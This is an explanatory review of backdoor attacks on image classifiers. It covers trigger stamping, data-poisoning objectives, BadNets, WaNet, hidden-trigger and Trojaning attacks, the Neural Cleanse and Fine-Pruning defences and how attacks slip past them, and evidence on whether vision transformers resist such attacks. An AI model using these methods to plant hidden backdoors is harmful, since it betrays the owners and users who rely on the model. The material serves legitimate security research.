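# Backdoor attacks on transformer networks: why transformers were first thought safe and the evidence that they are vulnerable

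## What a backdoor is, and how the two kinds of network read an image

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. On every other input the model works as its owner expects. The name comes from conventional software, where a backdoor might be a few lines of malicious code that let in anyone who types a secret password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) make this comparison in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, noting that both kinds of backdoor are hard to find because the system behaves normally on normal inputs.

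Researchers have studied backdoors in image classifiers since 2017, at first in convolutional networks, which then dominated computer vision. In 2020 a different design, the vision transformer, began to match those networks in accuracy, and developers soon tried it in face recognition and autonomous driving. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) wrote in *DBIA* that little was still known about whether backdoor attacks work on transformers.

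### Stamping the trigger and training the response

An image classifier with a backdoor might sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and get most ordinary photographs right. But whenever a particular small square appears in the picture, it outputs "matchstick", one of the ImageNet categories, whether the photograph shows a dog or a bridge. The square is the trigger, and "matchstick" is the target class, the label the attacker wants for any input with the trigger. Lv and colleagues used this label in their ImageNet experiments. Some attackers accept any wrong answer, but most of the literature concerns attacks with a target class.

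A short formula describes how the attacker puts the square into a picture:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot t$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, an array of pixel values, and $x'$ is the stamped one. The trigger pattern $t$ is an array of the same size. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The formula therefore replaces the pixels inside the square with the pattern and keeps the rest of the picture unchanged. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, the square measures 48 by 48 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, or 4.59% of the area.

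A mask can also take values between 0 and 1. With $m = 0.1$ over the whole picture, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern value of 50 becomes $0.9 \cdot 200 + 0.1 \cdot 50 = 185$, a change few people would notice. A faint trigger spread over the whole image in this way is called a blended trigger, while the square is a patch trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) adds another category, dynamic triggers, whose pattern depends on the picture. The boundaries between these categories vary from author to author. WaNet, a well-known attack that warps the image slightly, is classed as dynamic in that paper but as blended in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022).

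Stamping a picture does nothing unless the network has a response to the stamp. To create one, the attacker needs weights that solve two tasks together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\theta$ is its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $y$ is the correct label, and $y_t$ is the target class. The loss $L$ grows as the network's output gets further from the desired label. Training changes $\theta$ to make the total loss over many pictures small. The left term is small when the network labels clean pictures correctly, and the right term is small when it labels stamped ones "matchstick".

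*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the attack, gives an intuition for how one network can both classify clean pictures correctly and respond to the square. Two networks could run side by side, one classifying the picture and the other only detecting the square, with a final layer that overrides the classifier whenever the detector finds it. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the victim has fixed the architecture. But a large network has enough weights to include the detector, and the two tasks hardly interfere with each other, since clean pictures do not contain the square.

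When an attacker can only tamper with the training data, the victim's own training program minimises this objective, because the dataset contains stamped pictures labelled "matchstick" among the clean ones. The share of poisoned pictures, called the poisoning rate, sets the weight of the backdoor term. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), gives a general formulation in which each term is an average over its own pictures. In this formulation, the classic patch and blended attacks correspond to weighting the backdoor term by the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, which is 1/99 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

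Anyone who inspects the data can see that a stamped photograph of a dog labelled "matchstick" has the wrong label. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by stamping only photographs that show matchsticks, so every label is correct. The attacker relies on the network to associate the square with the class anyway. Such attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

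### Why an accuracy check misses it

An attacker wants a backdoored model to score high on two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that it assigns to the target class.

Lv and colleagues report both for DeiT, a vision transformer, before and after they planted the matchstick backdoor. Scaled to 10,000 test pictures, their percentages come to this:

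| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures with the correct label | 8,272 (82.72%) | 8,157 (81.57%) |
| Stamped pictures with the label "matchstick" | 8 (0.08%) | 9,738 (97.38%) |

The attacked model gave 115 fewer correct answers per 10,000 pictures, and the attacker controlled its answer on nearly every stamped picture. The untampered model put 0.08% of stamped pictures in the target class, close to the one in a thousand expected with 1,000 classes, so the square had no special effect on it. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the same measurement before any attack gave between 7% and 10%, presumably because about a tenth of the test pictures belonged to the target class. Success rates on datasets with few classes are therefore higher even before an attack.

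Gu and colleagues assume that the victim tests the model on labelled pictures they have held back and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target. The backdoored DeiT passes if the target is 80%. The victim normally has no untampered copy to compare it with, so they cannot tell that accuracy has dropped by about one percentage point.

A stricter accuracy target would not solve the problem, because the held-out pictures contain no squares and the bottom row of the table never enters the calculation. Two models could agree on every held-out picture and still have attack success rates of 0% and 100%. A larger test set would not help either, because a colour square of 48 by 48 pixels consists of 6,912 separate values, which an ordinary photograph will not reproduce by accident. The victim would have to know the trigger already to measure the attack success rate. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues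 note that the usual performance metrics tend to reveal data poisoning meant simply to make a model perform badly.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

A backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model, which distinguishes it from an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input altered so that an untampered model misclassifies it, often by changes too small for a person to see. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". In the table above, the model almost never classified the stamped photographs as matchsticks before the backdoor attack, but almost always did so afterwards. The photographs were the same both times, and only the model's weights had changed.

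The two attackers also work in a different order. Someone who makes adversarial examples starts from a finished model and searches for an alteration that fools it. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) points out that these alterations are not fixed in advance and vary from input to input. A backdoor attacker normally chooses the trigger, or a rule for generating it, before making the model respond to it. This difference is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Researchers have also found universal adversarial perturbations, single alterations that fool a network nobody has tampered with on many different pictures. It is therefore safer to distinguish the two attacks by whether the attacker tampered with the model.

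Vassilev and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks by the access they require, describing them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. This description fits an attacker who poisons a dataset, but it fits less well when the attacker edits the weights of a finished model, which needs no access to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues class that case as "model poisoning", while recognising that it can also produce a backdoor.

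Fixing one weakness may therefore not fix the other. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast any fix for adversarial examples, reasoning that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially. The two weaknesses are still related. Karayalçin and colleagues review work, mostly on convolutional networks, in which adversarial examples computed against a backdoored model tended to be classified as the attacker's target class. One explanation is that triggers are an extreme case of the superficial correlations that make adversarial examples possible.

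### Who is in a position to plant one

Most organisations use some data or pretrained models from outside, and each of these gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor.

The least powerful attacker can only poison the training data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker, perhaps an insider on a data-collection team, who knows neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training set. In their face-recognition experiments, about 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%.

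A malicious trainer has more freedom. The victim sends a dataset and a description of the network to a cloud service, which returns trained weights. A malicious service can add poisoned examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or set weights by hand, as long as the result fits the architecture and reaches the accuracy the victim asked for.

The remaining attacker alters a finished model and republishes it. In Lv and colleagues' scenario, Bob trains a good transformer and releases it in a public collection. Eve, an insider at the collection, plants a backdoor in the model and puts the altered version back, where Alice downloads it. Eve may have none of Bob's training data, so Lv and colleagues designed a data-free attack, the first on vision transformers.

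Li and colleagues set out what each side controls in three closely matching situations:

| Attacker | Attacker controls | Victim still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons the data | The training data | The dataset after receiving it, the training, the finished model and its use |
| Trains the model for the victim | The training data and the training procedure | The finished model and its use |
| Republishes a finished model | The data, the procedure and the model itself | How the model is used, and its weights if the victim has the files |

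Each row of the table gives the attacker more control and the victim less. An attack that works in one row therefore also works in the rows below it, while a defence carries over to the rows above. A successful poisoning experiment is thus evidence about all three situations, but an attack that needs the finished weights is no evidence about someone who can only add pictures to a dataset. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reports that most published attacks rely on poisoned data, with or without interference in training. Direct modification of the model is less common.

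### Convolutional networks: local filters

A convolutional network builds its answer from small local regions. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels has 27 weights. The network multiplies them by the pixel values under the filter and adds up the products. A high sum means that part of the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network repeats this with the same weights at every position, which produces a map of where the pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's maps, so edges can combine into corners, and corners into shapes.

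Each unit in a convolutional network depends on only a limited region of the image, which grows slowly from layer to layer. With 3 by 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, a unit in the second layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels and a unit in the tenth on 21 by 21. Real networks also shrink the feature maps between layers, which makes the region grow faster. Near the end, the network typically pools the maps over all positions and computes a score for each class.

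A filter that responds to the matchstick square in one corner responds to it anywhere else in the image, because its weights are the same at every position. In the early layers the square affects only nearby units, and its influence then spreads layer by layer.

### Vision transformers: patches, attention and the class token

The transformer comes from language processing, where it relates the words of a text to one another. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to pictures with as few changes as possible, using square patches in place of words. For a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ and patches of side $P$, the number of patches is

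$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \cdot 224}{16 \cdot 16} = 196,$$

that is, 14 rows of 14. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector, called a token, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. Without that addition, the network would have no information about how the patches were arranged.

Self-attention then mixes the tokens. From each token the network computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token by three learned matrices. Stacking the vectors of all tokens as rows gives the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the operation is

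$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one aligns with the key of the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by $V$ gives each token a new vector, which is a weighted average of the values of all tokens, including its own.

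Because softmax uses exponentials, the average can be very lopsided. Suppose that, for a given query, one patch scores 4 and the other 196 tokens score 0 (the total of 197 is explained below). The patch gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + 196)$, or about 22%. At a score of 6, it gets 67%.

The network runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately, and the block repeats. The standard "Base" model has 12 blocks with 12 heads each.

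The attention formula does not depend on the distance between patches, so a patch in the bottom right corner can affect one in the top left in the first block. A network built from small filters cannot connect such distant patches in its first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the lowest layers of trained transformers, some heads spread their attention over most of the image while others attended locally. The typical attention distance grew with depth.

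The 197th token, called the class token, is a learned vector that starts out the same for every picture, so at first it contains nothing about the picture being classified. It passes through all the blocks with the patches, and the network then computes the label from it alone. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) explains that this arrangement forces attention to carry information between the patches and the class token. If the 48-pixel trigger square lines up with the grid, it fills 9 of the 196 patches. It can produce the label "matchstick" only if attention moves some information from those patches into the class token, either directly or through other patches.

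Three vision transformers recur in research on backdoors. ViT, the original by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, outperformed comparable convolutional networks only after training on very large collections of up to 300 million images. DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, keeps ViT's architecture but needs only the roughly 1.3 million images in ImageNet, because it uses a better training recipe and, in some versions, an extra token that learns from a second network's predictions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced Swin in *Swin Transformer*. It starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, computes attention only inside local windows that shift from one layer to the next, and merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers.

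Swin therefore partly returns to the local processing of convolutional networks. It also has no class token and predicts the label from an average over the final patches. In its first layer, the matchstick square covers 144 of the 3,136 patches. Each window is only 28 pixels wide, so no single window contains the whole square.

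## What was known from convolutional networks

When vision transformers arrived, most of what researchers knew about backdoors in image classifiers came from convolutional networks. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, traces the earliest neural-network backdoor to 2013 but dates the surge of work to 2017, with computer vision as the main target. Over the next few years, researchers found attacks that needed less access to the victim's training and triggers that people were less likely to notice.

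### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control of training, who added a plainly visible trigger to training pictures and gave those pictures wrong labels. They first tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In every case the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of digits with the trigger, while its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In some runs they had to adjust the training settings before the network learned both to classify clean digits and to respond to the trigger, which an attacker who can only add pictures could not do.

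Their more realistic experiment used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues pasted it onto stop signs in the training pictures and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The three networks trained this way classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and one of the networks misclassified the sign.

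The three backdoored networks had average accuracies between 87.1% and 90.2% on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Accuracy changed more in the target class, genuine speed-limit signs. It fell in all three networks, and in the one backdoored with the bomb sticker it fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A victim who compared each class's accuracy with an honest network's might have become suspicious.

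Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the networks. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters appeared to recognise only the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present.

These neurons mattered in a test of whether the backdoor survives retraining. A user downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five categories instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers as they are and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. Accuracy on Swedish signs was then as follows:

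| Network the user started from | Clean signs | Signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, with the trigger neurons amplified | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the ordinary backdoored network's by 13.3. The often-quoted drop of 25% comes from the amplified version, in which the attacker strengthens the trigger neurons before publishing the network. The backdoor therefore persisted in a weaker form, since the attacker could make errors more frequent but could no longer choose which answer the network gave. The test was also fairly mild, because the user kept every convolutional layer, including the one with the trigger neurons.

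### Triggers that are harder to notice

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add training data but not control the training itself, and they used a fainter trigger. They blended either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random coloured noise into face photographs, labelled all of these photographs as one person and added them to the training data of a network trained to recognise 1,283 people. At a blend of 20%, the cartoon is visible like a watermark, but the noise is hard to notice.

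The attacker can blend the noise faintly into the training pictures, which someone may inspect, and more strongly into the picture later shown to the system. With 115 poisoned training pictures, noise at 20% was hard to see, but activating the backdoor reliably took a stronger blend. The attack success rate was 1.8% when the picture shown to the system contained 10% noise, 53.7% at 20% and 97.4% at 50%. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, against 97.83% without poisoning.

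The success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned pictures, mentioned earlier, came from a different trigger, purple sunglasses pasted over the eyes. Chen and colleagues also tested real sunglasses on five volunteers, photographing each from five angles. For two volunteers, the attack succeeded on every photograph with 40 poisoned pictures, half of them real photographs of the other volunteers in the glasses. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures. The rates are rough because there were only five photographs per person, but the experiment shows that a backdoor planted through the training data can respond to an ordinary object in front of a camera.

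*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a trigger that warps the picture slightly instead of blending in a pattern. The attacker randomly generates one smooth field of small displacements and applies it to every picture that should activate the backdoor. Each pixel of the warped picture takes its colour from a nearby point in the original.

Nguyen and Tran, like Gu and colleagues, assumed that the attacker fully controls training. Their attack on convolutional networks had a success rate between 98.8% and 99.9% on each of four datasets, which covered digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and faces. In a smaller test, they used a phone to photograph 50 warped pictures displayed on a screen, and 96% of the photographs still activated the backdoor.

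Nguyen and Tran's first networks responded to warped pictures, but they relied on scattered pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added pictures with slightly different warps and correct labels to the training data, so that the networks predicted the target class only in response to the chosen warp. A high success rate alone does not show which property of the trigger a network has learned.

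"WaNet - Imperceptible Warping-based Backdoor Attack" tested visibility by asking 40 people to judge whether pictures of traffic signs were genuine, after explaining how each attack works. They were wrong 28% of the time when the altered pictures were warped, and at most 7.7% of the time with four earlier kinds of trigger, including patches and blends. The warp was much harder to spot, but "imperceptible" is too strong, because the participants still recognised 61% of the warped pictures as altered, when guessing would have given about 50%.

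### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

All of these attacks leave wrong labels in the training data, even when the trigger is faint. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) presents a clean-label attack in which the trigger does not appear in the training data. It applies to a victim who takes a pretrained network, keeps most of its layers fixed and trains the final layers on new pictures. The attacker must know which pretrained network the victim will use and be able to add pictures to the new training set.

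Suppose the attacker wants photographs of dogs with a small patch to come out as "matchstick". Let $x'$ be a dog photograph with the patch, $u$ an ordinary photograph of a matchstick, and $g$ the part of the network that turns a picture into internal features. The attacker searches for a poisoned picture $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z}\; \lVert g(z) - g(x') \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - u \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

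The constraint limits how far any pixel value in $z$ may differ from its value in the matchstick photograph. In most of the experiments the limit was 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person still sees a matchstick and agrees with the label. The objective brings the features of $z$ close to those of the dog photograph with the patch. When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary moves to put $z$ on the matchstick side, and dog photographs with the patch fall on that side too. To make the attack work on new photographs and with the patch anywhere in the picture, Saha and colleagues computed many poisoned pictures together and varied the dog photograph and the position of the patch.

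The hidden-trigger attack was tested on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with ten pairs of ImageNet categories. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture, and the attacker added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on pictures stamped with the patch fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. With only two classes, every error put a picture in the target class, so the attack success rate was 56.3%. Poisoning with visible patches and wrong labels, as in BadNets, gave 57.6% with the same number of pictures, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less successful. A statistical test for detecting poisoned training data missed all 100 poisoned pictures in eight of the ten pairs.

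The attack was weaker on harder tasks. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned pictures, it succeeded on 69.3% of stamped pictures from one chosen class, but on only 30.7% when the stamped pictures could come from any class. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and one chosen source class, it succeeded on 36% with the same number of poisoned pictures.

The attack also depends on the victim keeping the pretrained features. In another experiment, Saha and colleagues matched features from the last convolutional layer. The success rate was 49.6% when the victim retrained only the final layer and 35.4% when they retrained all three fully connected layers. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report that the attack is ineffective against networks trained from scratch, which have no fixed features for the attacker to match. They overcame this limit by designing poisoned pictures for their effect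 on the weights during training.

### Planting a backdoor in a finished model

An attacker who can only download a finished model has no training data to poison. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They first simply continued training a face-recognition network on stamped photographs of other people from a public collection. The altered network misidentified people as the target in 99% of stamped pictures when they were not in its original training data, but in only 36% when they were. They argue that this kind of training changes the weights too little to override what the network has already learned about those people.

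In their eventual method, the attacker first chooses the trigger's outline and position, then selects a neuron in an inner layer with strong connections to the layer before it. An optimisation procedure changes the pixels inside the outline until they excite this neuron strongly, so the trigger's colours depend on the model. In one example, a plain logo gave the neuron a value of 0.1, and the optimised version raised it to 10. Arbitrary logos worked poorly because they affected many neurons weakly and none strongly.

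The attacker then uses the model to generate substitutes for the missing training pictures. For a face-recognition network, the attacker starts with an average of many faces from an unrelated public collection and uses the same kind of optimisation to change the pixels until the network identifies the picture as a particular person with almost complete confidence. The attacker repeats this for every person the network can recognise. Most of these pictures look nothing like the person, but they can replace real photographs in training. The attacker smooths them to remove sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the network might otherwise learn as features.

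Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the selected neuron and the output. The training data includes each reconstructed picture twice, once without the trigger and with its correct label, and once with the trigger and the target label. Retraining strengthens the connection from the selected neuron to the target class and adjusts other weights to keep the model's answers on ordinary inputs unchanged. The whole attack takes minutes to hours. The search for the trigger resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the attacker then also changes the model.

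Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked five networks. Four recognised faces, spoken digits, a person's age and the attitude of a sentence, and the fifth steered a car. On average, inputs stamped with the trigger produced the attacker's result 96.6% of the time when they came from the original datasets and 97.2% of the time when they came from other sources. Errors on ordinary inputs rose by an average of 2.35 percentage points. In the face and age networks, the trigger was visible, covering 7% of the picture at 70% transparency.

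### Two early defences and what they assume

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed a way to check a finished model using a set of clean, correctly labelled pictures. For each class, the defender computes the smallest patch that makes the network assign pictures from all other classes to it. Moving every picture into an ordinary class should take a large patch, whereas in the target class the attacker's trigger already provides a small one. If $\delta_c$ is the size of the smallest patch for class $c$, $t$ is the target class and $|T|$ is the size of the trigger, the method assumes that

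$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{c \neq t} \delta_c.$$

A class with an abnormally small patch is therefore suspect, and the patch approximates the trigger. The inequality holds only if the trigger is small and works on pictures from every class, and the search for outliers works only if most classes are uninfected. A warp of the whole picture is not a small trigger, and Nguyen and Tran's networks passed the check on all four datasets.

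Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove the backdoor instead of finding the trigger. They assumed, in line with the traffic-sign results, that a backdoor occupies neurons that clean pictures leave inactive. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, removes the least active neurons of the last convolutional layer, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Retraining alone often fails because clean pictures do not activate the backdoor's neurons, so the weights of those neurons hardly change. In a traffic-sign network, retraining alone lowered the attack success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%, while pruning and retraining together lowered it to 28.8%. In a face-recognition network, the combination lowered it from 100% to 0%. *Fine-Pruning* also showed that the assumption fails if an attacker who expects pruning makes the network use the same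 neurons for clean and stamped pictures. Pruning alone then did little, but the combined method still worked because retraining now changed the weights of the neurons that carried the backdoor.

### What could carry over to another architecture

The patch, blended and warping attacks rely only on a link between trigger and label. Their poisoned data contain only pictures and labels, and do not refer to filters or any other part of a network. Chen and colleagues' attacker does not know the victim's architecture. In one of their experiments, the victim trained only the last layer of a face-recognition network and took all earlier layers from a clean source. Eleven poisoned pictures with the noise pattern were enough for a success rate of 99.9%, so features learned from clean data already distinguished the noise from ordinary faces. The cartoon pattern needed 1,154 pictures to reach 92.7% on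 the same network. The difficulty of planting a backdoor can thus depend on how well the network's existing features pick up the trigger.

These results gave good reason to expect that poisoning would work on any network able to learn the trigger as a feature. But every image network in these experiments was convolutional, so the results did not show how many poisoned images a transformer would need or which triggers it would learn easily.

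Hidden-trigger poisoning and the Trojaning Attack depend more on a network's internal structure. The hidden-trigger attack needs features that the attacker can compute and that the victim will leave mostly unchanged. A pretrained transformer can provide such features, but nobody could tell from AlexNet how closely a transformer's features for a slightly altered picture of a matchstick would match those for a picture of a dog stamped with the trigger. The Trojaning Attack needs a neuron that a small region of the picture can excite strongly and that reliably affects the output. In a transformer, information from a patch passes through attention, whose weights change with the picture, rather than only through fixed weights as in the convolutional networks, so the method for choosing a neuron might need revision.

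Local processing matters most to the findings about where in the network a backdoor is located and whether its trigger works in different positions. Applying the same filters at every position probably helped Saha and colleagues' trigger work anywhere in the picture, although they also varied its position when making the poisoned pictures. A vision transformer has to learn from data that a pattern means the same thing in different places. The trigger-detecting filters in the digit classifier and the trigger neurons in the traffic-sign network were also found in convolutional layers.

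The defences also differ in how much they depend on the network's architecture. Neural Cleanse changes the input and observes the output, so a defender can run it on a transformer without modification. Its result still depends on how large a patch an uninfected class requires, which might differ between architectures. Fine-Pruning removes channels from a convolutional layer. It identifies inactive neurons by outputs at or near zero, which are common with the activation function in the networks that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested. They warned that they could not be sure Fine-Pruning would apply to other kinds of network.

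## Why it was an open question whether transformers were vulnerable

Nobody appears to have claimed in print that vision transformers were safe from backdoors. In November 2021, Lv and colleagues wrote that it was "still unknown" whether transformers were vulnerable to them, and noted that adversarial examples already fooled these networks. Researchers had also planted backdoors in text transformers by 2020, so self-attention alone did not prevent them.

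*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a "common belief" that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, where "robust" means only resistant to adversarial examples. This belief came from a series of experiments that began in March 2021, none of which involved a backdoor.

### Grounds for optimism

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked publicly available networks with adversarial examples. Their attacker knows the weights $\theta$ and looks for the change $\delta$ to a picture that raises the loss the most:

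$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

No pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that increase the loss and brings the picture back within the limit if a step exceeds it. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that the network still labels correctly.

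In the paper's 2022 revision, a small ViT had a robust accuracy of 55.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, compared with 28.2% for the best of seven conventional convolutional networks. This large gap was measured under a very small attack, since 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At 0.01, or about two and a half levels, no network in the comparison had a robust accuracy above 4%.

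Shao and colleagues then filtered the perturbations to find the source of the advantage. When only fine, rapidly varying patterns remained, at a limit of 0.01, ViT-Base kept 33.4% and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, kept 3.3%. When only smooth patterns remained, the ResNet was slightly ahead, at 59.0% to 55.8%. Shao and colleagues concluded that transformers rely less on fine details such as edges and lines, which correlate with the labels but are easy to disturb. Not every transformer had this advantage. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, Swin kept only 7.9% at the smallest limit, while the small convolutional network ResNet-18 kept 14.3%.

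*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also reports that transformers, and hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks, withstood attacks with bounded pixel changes better than convolutional networks did. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found mixed results in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They compared ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on about 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million pictures, and tested them on photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. ViTs pre-trained on the smallest collection were less robust than ResNets of similar size, while those pre-trained on the largest were more robust against most kinds of damage. On adversarial examples, which design did better depended on the attack. Among networks pre-trained on 12.8 million pictures, ResNets did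 better against a simple one-step attack and ViTs did better against PGD.

In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) used the boldest wording, asking whether ViTs might be "inherently more robust" and concluding that they were. They compared ViT with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of enlarged ResNets with similar pre-training, on six sets of difficult images. On degraded photographs, a large ViT had an error score of 45.45 and a somewhat larger BiT had 58.27, on a scale where AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scores 100. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but confusing photographs, the ViT classified 28.10% correctly, 4.3 times as many as the BiT. That ratio may overstate the ViT's advantage. As Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out, the makers of ImageNet-A selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the set may be harder for ResNets by design.

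*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested networks on ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen patches blacked out. With half of each picture gone, the small transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% correctly, while a ResNet-50 of about the same size classified only 0.1% correctly. The larger DeiT-Base reached 37% with nine tenths of the picture gone. The correlation between the final features before and after blacking out half the patches was 0.77 for DeiT-Base's class token and 0.13 for the ResNet's features. In the transformer's deeper layers, attention had shifted to the patches still visible.

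Such results could be taken as evidence either for or against resistance to a patch trigger. If a transformer can disregard a hundred black squares, it might also disregard a single coloured one. But the experiment also suggests that transformers could be vulnerable, because a network that can often name the object from a tenth of the patches can have its answer determined by only a few of them.

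### Grounds for doubt

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker full access to the model and allowed larger changes to each pixel, up to about 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Two of their six attacks reduced every network, transformer or convolutional, to a robust accuracy of 0%. Against PGD and a related method, no ViT kept a robust accuracy above 5.9%. They concluded that transformers offer no additional security against such an attacker. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' results, in which transformers had a lead only for much smaller changes.

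Mahmood and colleagues did find that adversarial examples made for one kind of network often failed on the other, a difference that looked useful for defence. Examples computed on a BiT fooled a large ViT less than 16% of the time on all three datasets, and those computed on the ViT fooled the BiT between 34% and 48% of the time.

A different objection concerned the comparisons themselves. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, pointed out that earlier studies had often set a large transformer against a small convolutional network, and that the two had gone through different training. They therefore compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-50, which has about as many weights, and trained both for the same number of passes over ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was nearly identical, at 76.8% and 76.9%. The transformer still came out ahead in two adversarial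 tests, until Bai and colleagues gave the ResNet a single ingredient from the transformer's recipe:

| Robust accuracy against | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with the borrowed ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, after training on adversarial examples | 40.32% | 32.26% | 40.27% (smoother activation function) |
| Up to four textured patches | 47.7% | 19.7% | 49.1% (CutMix) |

CutMix is a training technique that pastes a piece of one picture over another and mixes their labels accordingly. A network trained this way has been trained on many pictures containing foreign rectangles, which probably explains why one does less harm at test time. DeiT's training recipe includes CutMix by default. This may have contributed to the blackout results, because Naseer and colleagues compared DeiT with a ResNet-50 trained without such augmentation.

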